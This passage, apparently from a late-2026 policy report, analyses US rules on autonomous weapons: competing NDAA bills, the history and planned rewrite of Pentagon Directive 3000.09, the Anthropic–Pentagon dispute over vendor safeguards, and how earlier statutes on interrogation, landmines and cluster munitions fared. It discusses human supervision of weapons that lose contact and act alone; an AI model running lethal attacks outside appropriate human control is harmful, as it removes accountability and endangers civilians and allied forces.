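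This argument is weak. A munition that searches for 40 minutes and then chooses among several launchers does much more than steer in the last phase of its flight. The committee's tenth exemption also covers terminal guidance, but only toward a target that a person "individually designated", and only if the weapon does not discriminate among potential targets. That exemption would be almost pointless if the definition already excluded weapons that search for a whole class of targets. Still, someone could make the argument, and the Pentagon would be the first to rule on it.

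Even if the munition did not count as an autonomous weapon, part of the section would still apply to it. The committee's section also covers AI that helps to acquire or validate targets in lethal engagements, which describes the munition's recognition software, so the software would need a review and tests. But the most important outright prohibition here, the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, applies only to autonomous weapons and would not cover the munition.

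If the munition does count, one official must verify it before prototyping, before fielding, and then every three years. It is clearly a Level 2 weapon, so the full set of tests applies. It must record why it selected each launcher, which may be difficult because the weapon destroys itself, so it would have to transmit the records before impact. The conflict over shutdown arises if jamming cuts off contact with the munition. The general duty to monitor deployed weapons suggests that the munition should then break off, but the more qualified design rule might let it continue.

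Kelly's bill would deal with jamming more directly. Because the munition can attack without supervision once its link fails, the test director would have to certify it after a red team had jammed and deceived it. If the Army reprogrammed the munition to abandon its attack whenever it lost contact, it could argue that the munition always operates under supervision and needs no certificate. The incentive to make that change is sensible, but the change would also let an enemy with a good jammer defeat the weapon.

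Slotkin's bill would require appropriate supervision as well as judgment. The commander's choices before launch might satisfy the requirement for judgment, but it is less clear that anyone supervises a munition that has flown out of contact. To be safe, the Army might ask for a waiver, which would require the secretary to show that the munition makes no more mistakes than a trained operator. In this case, Schiff's bill would mainly require a named commander to answer for the attack and a new review if engineers materially changed the recognition software, perhaps by training it on a different launcher.

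The Beyer-Barrett bill could be the most restrictive for this weapon. While the link works, an operator who watches the video is exercising oversight, and the raw video might also count as the second source. Once the link fails, nobody can check the particular launcher that the munition has picked. A satellite photograph from that morning would show launchers in the square, but not that this object is one of them. Without the link, a strict reading would bar the munition from attacking for as long as the five-year rule lasted, though a looser reading would accept the photograph as enough.

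The texts therefore differ most on munitions that have lost contact, which is when autonomy is most useful to the Army. A munition with a reliable link could comply with nearly all of the texts. Jamming is common in modern war and is a large part of why militaries want weapons that can find their own targets.

### Disputes over definitions

The 2026 bills give some support to Tan's view that the Pentagon's definitions do not need an overhaul. The directive's definition is imperfect, but it comes with a statement that a type of target does not count as a specific group. The committee copied the definition without that statement and added the target-class clause, which suggests the opposite. Restoring the statement and deleting the clause would fix most of the problem.

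Kelly's bill does not define "supervision". The word could cover one person closely watching a single munition or glancing at a screen showing 40 of them. If it covers both, a manufacturer could avoid certification by adding a monitor and an abort button that nobody had time to use. A limit on the number of weapons per operator, or a minimum time to abort, would be harder to evade but would go out of date sooner.

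The U.S. Senate committee's definition of autonomy, by contrast, is too broad. It includes any capability that makes an action automatic, which would cover an autopilot or a proximity fuze. The committee limits the section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI for lethal targeting, but it also exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Targeting software is usually not a weapon system, so a lawyer could cite the exemption to keep a targeting program out of the review. The better reading is that the review covers such a program, because the scope clause expressly lists targeting AI and the committee would have had no reason to include it if the exemption removed it.

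The committee also defines the "decision to engage" as one that a human official makes to authorize force against a validated target. This fits a pilot who identifies a truck and then fires at it, but not the loitering munition, because the commander authorizes force before any human or machine has validated a particular launcher. The committee probably did not intend the definition to outlaw such weapons, though it could be read as assuming that a person would always approve a specific target. The phrase appears only where the committee lists the kinds of AI that the section covers, and it would be a very indirect way to outlaw weapons that other parts of the section clearly permit.

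The same bill uses two definitions of artificial intelligence. Section 1647 uses the same broad definition Gillibrand chose, from a 2020 law, while nearby sections on AI agents and on attacks against AI systems use one from the defense act for fiscal year 2019. The 2020 definition could include older target-recognition programs that the military does not consider AI. The Pentagon might end up with two inventories, with some software on only one.

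Some of these faults are drafting errors. The main requirement on human responsibility cites the wrong subsection for its exemptions, and the working group clause gives the under secretary for acquisition a role in pre-deployment reviews, but the review provisions do not mention that role. Negotiators can easily correct these errors if they notice them. The disagreement over weapons that search for a class of target is harder to resolve, because the Pentagon may well want the broader exclusion.

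### Where the defense bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version late on June 4, after heated debates on the Iran war and other matters, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. The Senate committee finished its own six days later. The bill then met opposition that had little to do with autonomous weapons. On July 14 a Senate motion to advance it failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, largely along party lines, as Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) reports.

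Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were also poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration. These tensions may help explain why a Republican-led committee accepted such detailed rules for a Republican administration.

The full Senate had still not passed a bill by mid-October. When the Senate doesn't pass one, the leaders of the two committees can negotiate a final text informally, using the Senate committee's draft instead, as they did for the 2025 act. Lobbyists had already begun appealing to these leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated October 6, to Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the chairman and senior Democrat of each committee. Reed co-wrote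 the bill on which section 1647 is based, and Wicker's majority accepted the section into the draft. Both are therefore likely supporters of the section in negotiations, although they have much larger matters to settle.

The bill's contents were still in dispute in November. Ioanes (2026) reported on November 12, in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, that Democrats wanted to remove provisions for closer cooperation with Israel on weapons technology. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the bill "almost done" in an undated update. Going into December, then, the talks were at a late stage, and it was not clear from the public record which rules on autonomous weapons would stay in the bill.

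Both chambers' versions address the subject, so negotiators are more likely to produce a weak provision than none. The House's order for a new policy would be the simplest compromise, and removing the metrics would make it easier for the White House to accept. Negotiators could also keep that order and use the Senate's list of design features as the minimum content of the policy, leaving the reviews to the Pentagon. The loitering munition would then face roughly the same approval process as it does now, but its designers would have to include a way to stop it where practicable.

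Both chambers must pass the same text before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise the defense bill and all the free-standing bills lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

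## How the policies have fared under successive administrations

If Congress passes nothing on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon will keep regulating them through its own directive, as it has since 2012. How much that matters depends on how likely officials are to weaken the directive. Its main standard stayed in place for more than thirteen years, through three changes of party in the White House, before President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. The nuclear pledge is newer. The Biden administration made it in 2022, and the second Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026.

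### The 2012 directive and its renewal under Trump

Ashton Carter signed the first edition on November 21, 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that wants a treaty against many autonomous weapons, credits the United States as the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained most of today's rules, including the standard of appropriate human judgment, the two-stage senior review and the deputy secretary's waiver. This first edition also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if their radio link failed, they would not start choosing targets that an operator had not selected.

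The first Trump administration had an early opportunity to change the policy. Under Pentagon rules, officials should update or cancel a directive within ten years, and Human Rights Watch notes that the department renewed this one in 2017 for another five years. The amendment is dated May 8, less than four months after the inauguration, and changed only titles and references. The renewal is some evidence that the policy could survive a change of party, but weaker evidence that the president's appointees agreed with it, because they may have seen the renewal as routine paperwork.

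### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

The ten-year limit also helps explain why the Biden administration revised the directive when it did, since the first edition turned ten in November 2022. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, said beforehand that the fundamental approach "remains sound", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. According to a Pentagon news story, reposted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department updated the directive because of new technology, its own reorganization and a changed security environment, but left the core unchanged.

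Outside experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) mostly agreed that the new flowchart and working group had made a vague review process clear enough to follow, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons.

The standard of human judgment stayed the same, but some smaller edits tightened the rules and others loosened them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) tightened them by requiring a weapon to stay within its commander's intended area as well as the intended time. It also directed reviewers to consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, and it applied the department's AI ethics principles to weapons.

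Other edits loosened the rules. The 2012 exemptions for supervised defensive weapons covered only the defense of staffed bases and crewed platforms, and the 2023 text added uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Under the 2012 text, testing was meant to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, whereas the new text calls for "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch, which counts six uses of that phrase, considers it weaker. It is, although no amount of testing could really ensure that a weapon would work as expected.

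The 2023 policy also changed the waiver. The 2012 version let the deputy secretary waive the senior review's requirements in an emergency, except for the legal review. The 2023 clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | June 2026 order to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs must allow "appropriate levels" | The same | Not mentioned; AI must be controllable and respect the chain of command |
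| Reviewers | Under secretary for policy, acquisition chief, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the research chief or acquisition chief, depending on the stage | Not mentioned |
| Waiver of senior review | Deputy secretary, but not for the legal review | Deputy secretary, with no exception in the clause | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Must "ensure" proper function | Must give "sufficient confidence" | Must be "rigorous" |
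| Next revision | Within ten years | Within ten years | An update within 90 days, then yearly review |

### The senior review in practice

A policy can stay in force for years because nobody needs to break it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. When advocacy groups asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official would not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials were still declining to answer nine months later. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

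For at least the first six years, then, the review had apparently not delayed a single weapon, so officials gave up little by keeping it. The review may also have discouraged program managers from choosing designs that would have needed three senior signatures, but the public record does not show whether this happened. If it did not, the policy's long life is little guide to what officials will do when the review blocks a weapon they badly want.

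That situation may be getting closer. Tan describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Tan also notes that there are no reports of the US military fielding an offensive weapon of this kind, but the Pentagon has not directly denied having one.

### The January 2026 memo and the dispute with Anthropic

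The second Trump administration's first changes were to contracts rather than to the directive. In a memo on January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and, NOTUS reports, called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force". The Arms Control Association took the requirement to imply that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

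Because the directive is policy rather than statute, a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" cannot count on the directive's limits staying in place. If Congress put a limit into law, a use that broke it would no longer be lawful, and the limit would in effect apply to every contract with that phrase. Supporters of codification seldom mention this benefit.

Anthropic rejected terms that would have removed its safeguards on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but it did not refuse all military work. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

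The government argued that a company should not decide how the military uses a tool. In early June the White House raised the concern that a vendor might switch off a system in the middle of a conflict. Later that month a defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The same official said that a human is always in the loop. If so, the safeguard on weapons would have had little effect on the Pentagon's daily operations. The dispute was mainly about who had the authority to set the limit.

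The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the administration told agencies to stop using its products. Hoodline (2026), citing CBS News, reports that a federal judge later temporarily blocked both measures, though a temporary order does not settle the dispute.

The dispute did not change the directive. Anthropic's safeguard was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which allows fully autonomous weapons after senior review. Removing the safeguard would have left that policy unchanged. But the episode showed how strongly the department's leaders objected to a restriction they could not lift themselves, and a statute would be another such restriction.

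### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The old ten-year limit set only a latest date. Officials can review the directive every year without changing it, but each review gives them a chance to remove a requirement that has become inconvenient.

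The president gave few instructions about the new directive's content. It should lead to "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and operational authorities, and it should fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requiring AI to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested.

The memorandum does not mention human judgment, the senior review or the waiver. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors have too little regard for it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is stronger than the directive's standard in one respect, because it seems to call for supervision after a weapon is in use, whereas a commander can satisfy the directive largely through a good decision before launch. But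 the definition does not require a person to do the monitoring, or the correction to come before the weapon strikes.

Several of the memorandum's provisions deal with the conflict over vendors. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls this the most striking provision and connects it to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. They may make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The 2023 directive, by contrast, sets no time limit on waivers of the review of an autonomous weapon.

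The White House also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, for sensitive national security issues. If the annex covers weapons, an unclassified directive might not contain all the rules.

### Senator Gallego's letter

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rushed revision of the directive could lead to weapons that kill American troops, allies or local civilians by mistake, but did not argue that the directive should stay exactly as it was.

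The letter connects this to American bases abroad. A host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces after a serious accident, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by deceiving a poorly tested weapon. This is a good reply to the argument that safeguards only slow the military down, because the military could lose access to territory it needs if testing lapsed.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. The questions covered protection against friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon office for these weapons, had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He did not ask directly whether the new directive would keep the requirement for appropriate human judgment, but he did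 ask about safeguards if a revision limited it.

In mid-June Gallego told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied, but the deadline was more than a week away. The department does not have to answer a letter from one senator. The defense committees would still learn of a rewrite through the 30-day notice that Congress requires, but only after it had happened.

### The revised targeting doctrine

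Later in June, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets and expected AI to play a larger part, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), humans initiate actions under the present rules, but the new doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals might require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, and its Chinese-language story retells an English one, so the exact wording needs some caution.

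A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision came out of years of study. If so, it was under way long before the president's June order and was not a response to it.

The revision's sentence about future systems would not let anyone field them without the senior review. Doctrine tells commanders how to plan and fight, and the 2023 directive requires joint doctrine on autonomous weapons to follow the directive. The revision is more useful as a sign of what military planners expect. If AI initiates an attack and a person only supervises, the person's role is to stop mistakes, and stopping a mistake in a few seconds is harder than deciding whether to attack in the first place.

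### The missing rewrite

On July 24, Tan described the update as still pending. The September 3 deadline has since passed, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign of a rewritten directive. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. Keeping the text secret would be a change of practice, because the department cleared both earlier editions for public release.

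Readers cannot tell from public documents whether the department has changed the wording on human judgment, senior review and waivers. The 2023 edition is the latest public text and may still be current policy, but a newer version may exist.

Meanwhile, the department has been moving quickly on the weapons themselves. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. If Congress does not legislate, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

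This means that more officials will soon have a stake in fielding autonomous weapons quickly, and that the senior review may get in their way much more often than it did in the 2010s. None of this shows that the department has relaxed its safeguards.

### How much the record shows about durability

The record supports people who think a law is unnecessary. Officials had good opportunities to drop the human judgment standard in 2017 and 2023 but kept it both times, under presidents of different parties. The 2023 revision came after a decade of progress in AI and made the review easier to use. The 2026 order calls for an update, not a repeal. Horowitz is not very worried about the order but still favors legislation, telling NOTUS that this is a place "where Congress could make a difference".

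The 2026 order, however, shows how little it takes to reopen the policy. The president did not need a vote, a hearing or a public explanation of what was wrong with the 2023 text. Officials had announced the previous revision in advance and defended its basic approach in interviews. This time the department had three months, and outsiders do not know whether it has finished. If it missed the deadline, that would suggest that internal disagreement or ordinary bureaucracy can delay a revision even when the president wants it quickly, though the delay would protect the existing policy only until someone signs a new one.

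The directive was not reversed after the changes of president in 2017 and 2021, and the result of the third change is not yet known. The insurance test for codification, which compares the chance of a wrongful reversal with the costs of a law, is one way to judge how reassuring this record should be. With the invented figures for a law that kept current weapons policy and allowed few waivers, the law was worth passing if that chance was above 6 percent.

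Laplace's rule of succession is a textbook method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It adds one to the number of reversals and two to the number of opportunities:

(0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%

This estimate is not a serious forecast, because with only two cases it depends mostly on the method's starting assumption. It also counts any reversal, not just a wrongful one. But under the same method, the estimate would fall below 6 percent only after 15 uneventful changes of president. The thirteen years contain too few real tests to show that the risk is small.

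The earlier tests were also easy. In 2017 no weapon had been through the senior review, and in 2023 the officials who rewrote the policy already supported it. The current rewrite is the first by an administration that has publicly called bureaucracy an obstacle to military AI, so its result will be more informative than all the earlier results.

### Changes of wording and losses of control

A new directive could reword the old one extensively without changing human control, as several edits in the 2023 revision show. The department deleted "human" before "operator" in its main definition, but it also defined an operator as a person. It replaced "shall" with "will" throughout because its style guide discourages "shall". It also removed several references to "control", including one to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. Human Rights Watch objected because control covers the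 physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the decision to use it. An official replied that the word had caused confusion with "judgment". The new text still requires designers to guard against unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system".

The 2023 edition's omission of the lost-communications rule is harder to judge. A drone that chose its own targets whenever its link failed would still need senior review, because it would have an autonomous mode, but that protection now depends on officials applying the definitions correctly.

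Human control can also shrink without any change to the policy's text. Tan gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones are allowed to search for each tank separately, they are doing much of the selecting, but the department could still argue that the commander chose the group. The 2023 definitions do not specify how far a group can spread out before it stops being the same group.

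Procedures below the level of the directive also matter. Tan points to Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The company and its customers choose to operate the drones this way, since the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have an operator approve its targets. A future commander with an approved autonomous mode could stop requiring that approval without any change to the policy.

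For the same reason, the most important edits in a rewritten directive might be to its definitions and review rules rather than to the sentence about human judgment. The department could keep that sentence but broaden "specific target group" to include any tank of a certain model. Many munitions that now count as autonomous would then count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. The department could also let a lower official grant waivers, or drop the under secretary for policy from the review. Each of these changes would reduce outside checks on a weapon's design more than rewording the sentence on human judgment would.

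The rewrite could equally strengthen the policy. Tan wants the department to explain how tightly a target group must be defined. CSIS wants it to treat the whole chain of software that finds and attacks a target as a weapon system, which could bring planning tools under rules that now cover only the weapon. Both changes would probably make the directive longer and stricter, and an administration that wants speed may not welcome them.

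Even fully preserving the rule on human control would not prevent every serious failure, because a person with full authority to refuse a strike can still approve it based on a bad record. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date.

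## What happened to other military rules with and without a statute

Directive 3000.09 has never been a statute, so its history cannot show whether a law would have protected it better. Some evidence comes from the rules on interrogation, antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and low-yield nuclear weapons, because Congress wrote at least part of each into law.

Presidents changed the policies more often than Congress changed the laws, but only one law, the limit on interrogation, has never lapsed, been waived or been repealed.

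### Interrogation

In the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005, Congress restricted the military to the interrogation methods listed in the Army's field manual. The act also banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any agency, but it did not hold the CIA to the manual. In 2008 Congress passed an intelligence bill that would have done so, but President George W. Bush vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. This supports the argument for codifying a rule while the president still agrees with it.

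President Obama then imposed the rule without Congress. He signed Executive Order 13491 on January 22, 2009, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade and customs law. The order held all government personnel and contractors to the manual. A task force that included the CIA unanimously supported this approach, according to the Center for Victims of Torture's *McCain Feinstein Amendment Factsheet* (2015). But the next president could have revoked the order without Congress. On June 16, 2015, Senator Patrick Leahy told the Senate that Congress had "unfinished business", according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015). That day, the Senate voted 78 to 21 to adopt an amendment by John McCain and Dianne Feinstein.

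The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–92* (2015), the fiscal year 2016 NDAA, included the amendment as section 1045 and took effect on November 25. The section applies to anyone US agents hold in an armed conflict and forbids any technique the manual does not authorize and list. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law enforcement bodies are exempt. Agencies must also notify the Red Cross of detainees and give it prompt access to them. The section has no waiver or expiry date.

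The Pentagon writes the manual and could rewrite it, so the drafters faced the same problem as anyone who wants to codify Directive 3000.09. They defined the manual as the edition then in effect "or any similar successor". They also required the secretary of defense to review it every three years, to make sure that its methods do not involve force or the threat of force, and to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. The definition is more flexible than the one in Senator Slotkin's bill, which refers only to the 2023 edition of the directive, but someone would have to decide whether a new manual was "similar" enough.

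Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding. In January 2017, newspapers published a draft executive order that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of whether to reopen the CIA's secret prisons. The White House denied that the draft was its document, and Trump never signed it.

Section 1045 would still have bound the CIA to the manual even if Trump had revoked the 2009 order, as McCain said publicly. But Trump also said he would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who did not think torture worked. Mattis's opposition might well have been enough without the law. PolicyRisk's *Limitation on interrogation techniques* shows that the limit was still in the US Code in April 2026.

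### Antipersonnel landmines

Presidents have set the rules on using landmines almost entirely by policy and have changed them repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) traces the changes from 1996, when President Clinton ended the use of "persistent" mines everywhere except the Korean demilitarized zone. Persistent mines do not destroy or deactivate themselves. In 2004 the Bush administration promised to stop using them in Korea too after 2010, but rejected the goal of joining the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. In 2014 the Obama administration prohibited the use of any antipersonnel mine outside the Korean Peninsula.

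The first Trump administration cancelled Obama's policy on January 31, 2020 and let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances. President Biden restored Obama's limit to the Korean Peninsula on June 21, 2022. The Heritage Foundation (2022), which opposed Biden's decision, counted four policy changes in 18 years. A fifth followed on December 2, 2025, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. The Department of War (2025) adopted an interim policy with no geographic limits and ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. Much of the interim policy repeats the 2020 text.

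One part of the policy survived, though no statute required it. Hegseth kept the commitment not to use persistent mines and a requirement that every activated mine be built to destroy itself within 30 days. The commitment probably lasted because self-destructing mines gave commanders most of what they wanted, so no president had much reason to drop it.

Conduct also changed much less than policy. US forces scattered 117,634 mines over Iraq and Kuwait in 1991 and are known to have used only one since, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Antipersonnel Landmine Transfers* (2024). The United States has not produced antipersonnel mines since 1997. Human Rights Watch estimates that once the stockpile runs out, restarting production would take several years and millions of dollars. A policy can therefore have lasting effects if officials dismantle the means of reversing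 it, even though the next president can quickly revoke it.

Congress instead restricted exports. Section 1365 of the fiscal year 1993 NDAA banned the sale or transfer of antipersonnel mines for one year from October 23, 1992. Congress extended this moratorium six times, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Two of the extensions, in 2002 and 2007, came under President Bush, who did not want to join the mine ban treaty. The last extension lengthened the ban to 22 years, and the notes list no later one, so the ban appears to have lapsed in October 2014.

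Even specialists seem to have missed the moratorium's expiry. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020) described it as current law, although its own footnote gave 2014 as the end of the final extension. Congress had revisited the moratorium six times and then apparently stopped. A sunset clause for rules on autonomous weapons may therefore not work as its supporters assume, by making Congress look at the subject again.

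Biden's 2022 landmine policy prohibited transfers except for mine clearance and destruction. In November 2024, ten years after the moratorium apparently lapsed, the State Department announced that it would give Ukraine self-destructing antipersonnel mines, and a second shipment followed in December. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this a "limited exception" to a policy that remained in place. Biden did not need to revoke the policy or ask Congress for a vote. If the moratorium had still been in force, he would have had to persuade Congress to change it or find a power to override it in some other law.

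Hegseth's interim policy also promises not to transfer mines "except as provided for under U.S. law". The 2020 policy contained nearly the same promise, but the promise means much less without the moratorium. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that it is unclear whether Trump has continued the transfers to Ukraine.

Congress once tried to restrict the use of a weapon by law. Section 580 of a 1996 appropriations law banned US forces from using antipersonnel mines for one year, starting in February 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, from August 1998, records that the Clinton administration was asking Congress to repeal the ban before it began. Lawmakers had found it easier to restrict mine exports, which mattered little to American commanders, than to restrict the use of a weapon those commanders might want in a war.

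### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later, so the American rules focus on the failure rate.

In June 2008 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 the military use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, a senior regional commander would have to approve the use of any that failed more often. The delay gave the Pentagon ten years to develop replacements, but it also meant that the main restriction would take effect under a later administration.

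On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the restriction would have begun, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The Pentagon did not have enough of the more reliable weapons and did not want to give up the old ones, particularly given a possible war in Korea. The new policy let commanders keep approving the older munitions, with no end date. The 2008 policy had lasted more than nine years, but mostly because its hardest requirement had not yet taken effect. The directive's senior review was similarly undemanding at first.

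Congress had applied the same 1 percent standard to exports in December 2007, six months before Gates acted. It put the rule in an appropriations law and repeated it in later ones. The rule prohibited transfers of cluster munitions with a higher failure rate and required buyers to agree not to use them where civilians were known to be present.

In July 2023 President Biden approved a transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine anyway. The Pentagon put the shells' failure rate at no more than 2.35 percent, still above the legal limit. Biden relied on the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which lets a president provide some aid despite other legal restrictions when doing so is vital to national security. Human Rights Watch counts eight announcements of cluster munition transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024.

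The president's power to set aside the export rule was in a different law, so someone who read only the rule would not have known about it. That power covers foreign aid and would not let a president set aside a statute on America's own autonomous weapons. But other emergency powers might, so drafters of such a statute have good reason to search for them.

Congress could also have stopped the transfers, but a week after Biden's decision the House voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to prohibit them. The rule was therefore weaker than it looked partly because most House members did not want to apply it to Ukraine.

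The restrictions on the military's own use have not returned. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the Pentagon under Hegseth has moved ahead with cluster munitions and loosened its limits on landmines.

### Low-yield nuclear weapons

The research ban on low-yield nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a repeal. Section 3136 of the fiscal year 1994 NDAA, which became law on November 30, 1993, prohibited research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Supporters feared that a president might be more willing to use a smaller weapon.

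The George W. Bush administration asked Congress to lift the ban in 2003. Officials argued that it discouraged legitimate work because scientists could not always tell in advance whether an idea might lead to a prohibited weapon. Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther raised much the same worry about AI in nuclear command networks twenty years later. The Republican-controlled Congress repealed the ban in section 3116 of the fiscal year 2004 NDAA on November 24, 2003, six days before its tenth anniversary.

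The same section, however, required the Energy Department to get specific authorization from Congress before beginning engineering development of a low-yield weapon. That requirement was still in force in 2018, so the first Trump administration had to ask Congress when it proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Congress agreed in the fiscal year 2019 NDAA, and the Navy had deployed the warhead by early 2020.

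The ban therefore forced two administrations to make their case in public and win votes. Both succeeded while their own party controlled Congress. The annual defense bill helps members get a restriction into law, but it also gives opponents a chance every year to remove it.

### How long the rules lasted

The table counts each rule from the date it was announced or enacted until a government replaced it, let it lapse or first set it aside. For rules still in force, it counts to December 2026.

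| Rule | Form | Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army manual binds military interrogators | Statute | Dec. 2005 to present | Almost 21 years | Still in force |
| Army manual binds all agencies | Executive order | Jan. 2009 to Nov. 2015 | 6 years 10 months | Congress codified it |
| The same rule after codification | Statute | Nov. 2015 to present | 11 years | Survived a possible reversal in 2017 |
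| Bush landmine policy | Policy | Feb. 2004 to Sept. 2014 | 10 years 7 months | Obama tightened it |
| Obama landmine policy | Policy | Sept. 2014 to Jan. 2020 | 5 years 4 months | Trump cancelled it |
| First Trump landmine policy | Policy | Jan. 2020 to June 2022 | 2 years 5 months | Biden cancelled it |
| Biden landmine policy | Policy | June 2022 to Dec. 2025 | 3 years 5 months | Trump rescinded it |
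| Ban on landmine exports | Statute | Oct. 1992 to Oct. 2014 | 22 years | Apparently lapsed |
| Limit on using cluster munitions | Policy | June 2008 to Nov. 2017 | 9 years 5 months | Pentagon replaced it before the deadline |
| Limit on exporting cluster munitions | Statute | Dec. 2007 to July 2023 | 15 years 7 months | Biden overrode it for Ukraine |
| Ban on low-yield weapons research | Statute | Nov. 1993 to Nov. 2003 | 10 years | Congress repealed it |

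Whether the statutes in the table lasted longer than the policies depends on how one counts. The shortest-lived statute lasted ten years, longer than every policy except Bush's on landmines. But the four landmine policies could instead count as one policy against persistent mines, which has survived every change of president since 2004. The directive's standard of human judgment has also outlasted the ban on low-yield research, without a statute to protect it.

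Cases in which a president wanted to depart from a law are more useful, and there are arguably three: low-yield weapons in 2003, interrogation in 2017 and cluster munitions in 2023. In 2003 Congress repealed the law. In 2017 the law may have prevented the change, with help from Defense Secretary Mattis. In 2023 the president used a waiver.

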